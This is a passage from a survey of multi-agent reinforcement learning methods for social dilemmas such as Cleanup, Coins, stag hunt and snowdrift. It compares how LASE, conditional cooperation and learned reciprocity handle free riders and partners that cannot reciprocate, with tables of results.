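Besides the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Kong and colleagues used four games that unfold over time:

- **Coins:** two agents collect coins on a small grid, as in the earlier work.
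- **Cleanup:** four agents have to stand on waste to remove it and have no beams for cleaning or fining.
- **Stag hunt:** any of four agents can take a hare for 1 point alone, or join at least one other to share 10 points for a stag.
- **Snowdrift:** an agent that clears a drift pays 4 points, and all four agents, including that one, receive 6.

The LASE experiments compared it with selfish learners, inequity-averse agents, agents rewarded for influencing others, agents trained on the group's total reward, and LIO agents, which learn to give others reward without reducing their own. LASE groups came close to the highest possible total reward in two games, which is 20 in the stag hunt and 120 in the snowdrift game. In Coins and Cleanup, they did better than every method except training on the group's total.

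In larger versions with eight agents, the total rewards were:

| Game | LASE | Inequity aversion | Influence | LIO | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 56.5 | 20.8 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Snowdrift | 232.6 | 227.8 | 207.5 | 20.3 | 135.0 |

The advantage is large in Cleanup, but in the snowdrift game the lead over inequity aversion is only 2%, and the paper gives no margins of error for these totals.

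In a four-agent Cleanup run that Kong and colleagues examined closely, one agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples. The other three gave it more reward than they gave one another, which narrowed the gap between its reward and theirs.

In a further Cleanup test, a LASE agent played with a cleaner that always cleaned, a defector that always went for apples and an agent that moved at random. LASE gave the most to the cleaner, less to the random agent and the least to the defector. The test measured these gifts but not whether LASE earned as much as a selfish agent would have. A defector that receives no gifts can still collect apples and so benefit from the cleaning.

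In the other test, the partners were three selfish agents that could learn. A group of four selfish agents earns almost nothing in this game. With one LASE agent present, one of the selfish agents learned to clean in return for gifts, while the LASE agent and the other two collected apples. Those two were free riders, neither cleaning nor paying the cleaner, but the LASE agent still ended up better off than in a selfish group. When Kong and colleagues replaced the LASE agent with one trained on the group's total reward, the group earned about as much, but the new agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing.

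LASE's defence against exploitation depends on estimating each partner's contribution accurately. In Coins, the estimates varied more than three times as much when the agent had to infer its partner's view as when the researchers supplied the real one. With a noisy estimate, the agent can reward a defector or fail to reward a cooperator. Replacing the prediction of the partner's actions with equal probabilities had little effect on total reward, but the agents gave away more of their reward (34% instead of 22% in Coins).

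### Conditional cooperation

An older defence is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. In games played over many steps, cooperating can take a series of actions, so an agent can't just copy the last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore trained two policies, a cooperative one on the sum of both players' rewards and a selfish one on the agent's own reward. Their agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates how much the partner gains and adds this to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.

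In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so one round of punishment is enough to make defecting unprofitable. A partner that always defects would still get 4 points every other round, because the agent cooperates again after each punishment. The agent's Safety score would then be −0.5 per round. With nine rounds of punishment, the score would be −0.1, but a mistaken punishment would also last nine rounds.

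The results in Coins were:

| Strategy | Reward with a copy of itself | Safety | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Tit-for-tat with a running debt | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Defect forever after any deviation | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only tit-for-tat made cooperation the better choice for its partner. A selfish agent trained against the tit-for-tat agent learned to cooperate, and both earned more than two selfish agents did. The strategy in the last row treats any unexpected action as a defection. Two separately trained agents rarely act exactly alike, so even when both use this strategy, they soon defect on each other. The running debt avoids this because it leaves out actions that bring the partner no gain.

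An agent that cannot see its partner's actions can use its own reward to judge whether the partner is cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, set a threshold slightly below what the agent would earn if both cooperated. The agent cooperates while its average reward is above the threshold and acts selfishly while it is below. With a threshold of 2.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a constant defector could exploit the agent only in the first round. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, over a long enough game, a partner that keeps the agent below its threshold earns no more than it would under mutual defection.

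Judging a partner by results is risky when the results depend on luck. In one version of Pong, an agent that scores earns 1 and its partner loses 2. The reward-based agent had a Safety score of −4.6, similar to tit-for-tat's −5.2. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the penalty to a one-in-ten chance of losing 20, which is the same on average. Over 1,000 steps, the reward-based agent's score fell to −12.2, compared with −3.1 for tit-for-tat, because a defector could score many times before the loss appeared. Bad luck can also lower the average enough to make a cooperative partner look like a defector.

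Both methods need later rounds in which to respond. If the agents know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. Willis and colleagues add that it can be hard to notice when a partner is doing less than its share.

### Learned reciprocity

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built reciprocity into the reward instead of switching between two policies. Their agents, called imitators, have the intrinsic reward

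$$-(\text{own niceness} - \text{partner's niceness})^2,$$

where niceness measures how much an agent's recent actions have raised another's expected return. A network learns this measure from the partner's actions and the imitator's own rewards. An imitator loses reward if it is less nice than its partner, but also if it is nicer, so it stops helping when the partner does.

Eccles and colleagues trained one selfish agent with four imitators in Cleanup and Harvest. In both games, the group did much better than five selfish agents. In Cleanup, the selfish agent sometimes went to the river, and several imitators followed it. The selfish agent went because its own defection quickly spread through the group and left it with fewer apples. When copies of this trained agent continued learning without imitators, they soon stopped cleaning.

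Imitators therefore give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate, but only if it can learn from their response. In Coins, the imitators cooperated less than the tit-for-tat agents, perhaps because small changes in niceness are a less clear signal than a sudden switch to defection. The Reciprocators of Zhou and colleagues, which keep a running balance of help and harm, apply the same principle.

### Partners that cannot give anything back

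All these defences withhold help from a partner that gives none, whatever the reason. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game, the Partner has no actions, so it cannot affect the Possessor's reward. A LASE agent in the Possessor's place would give the Partner nothing because it had contributed nothing, although the Partner depends on it entirely. In the 2-D field, a LASE agent would also give nothing to an agent that had often helped it but was now immobile, because LASE calculates each gift from the current step. An agent that kept a balance of help given and received over time would still owe that partner something.

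Eccles and colleagues state that their method does not apply to games where agents have different actions or payoffs, because the imitator uses one measure of niceness for both sides. They suggest indirect reciprocity, where agents help those who have helped others.

*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning (2022)* addresses a related case, in which A can help only B, B only C, and C only A. Ordinary tit-for-tat fails here because B can never repay A. The paper's agents represent who can help whom as a network and look for closed loops that leave out defectors. This extends cooperation to agents that can help someone other than their helper, but not to those that can help nobody, because they can't be part of a loop.

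Homeostatic coupling has the opposite weakness. A coupled agent feeds a partner that can't reciprocate, and for the same reason it feeds one that could forage but doesn't. To tell them apart, it would have to estimate what the partner could have done for itself, and none of the coupling experiments includes such an estimate. LASE compares a partner's action with the alternatives, but only by their effect on the agent that gives.

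The table shows how well each motive or defence serves the agent that has it. "Tested" means the result comes from an experiment, "derived" means it comes from a calculation or follows from the design, and "unknown" means neither is available.

| Motive or defence | Free riding | False signals of need | A partner that stays needy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic coupling | Gives nothing to a well-fed partner (derived) | A wrong signal stops help (tested); false need draws help (derived) | Keeps feeding it (derived) |
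| Fixed prosocial weight on points | Exploited (tested) | Does not respond to need (derived) | Gives no extra help for need (derived) |
| Guilt | Safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma once it expects defection (derived); fails in mixed Cleanup groups (tested) | Unknown | Keeps feeling the penalty while the partner is behind (derived) |
| Envy | Deters over-harvesting through costly fines (tested) | Unknown | Gives no help (derived) |
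| Influence reward | Defects against a constant defector (derived); otherwise unknown | Does not respond to need (derived) | Gives no extra help for need (derived) |
| Sympathy function | Depends on its constant (derived) | Unknown | Gives more weight to the agent with worse prospects (derived) |
| LASE | Gives least to a defector (tested) | Unknown | Gives nothing for need alone (derived) |
| Conditional cooperation | Limits the loss, less well when rewards depend on luck (tested) | Does not respond to need (derived) | Withholds help (derived) |
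| Learned reciprocity | Leads a selfish learner to cooperate (tested) | Does not respond to need (derived) | Withholds help (derived) |
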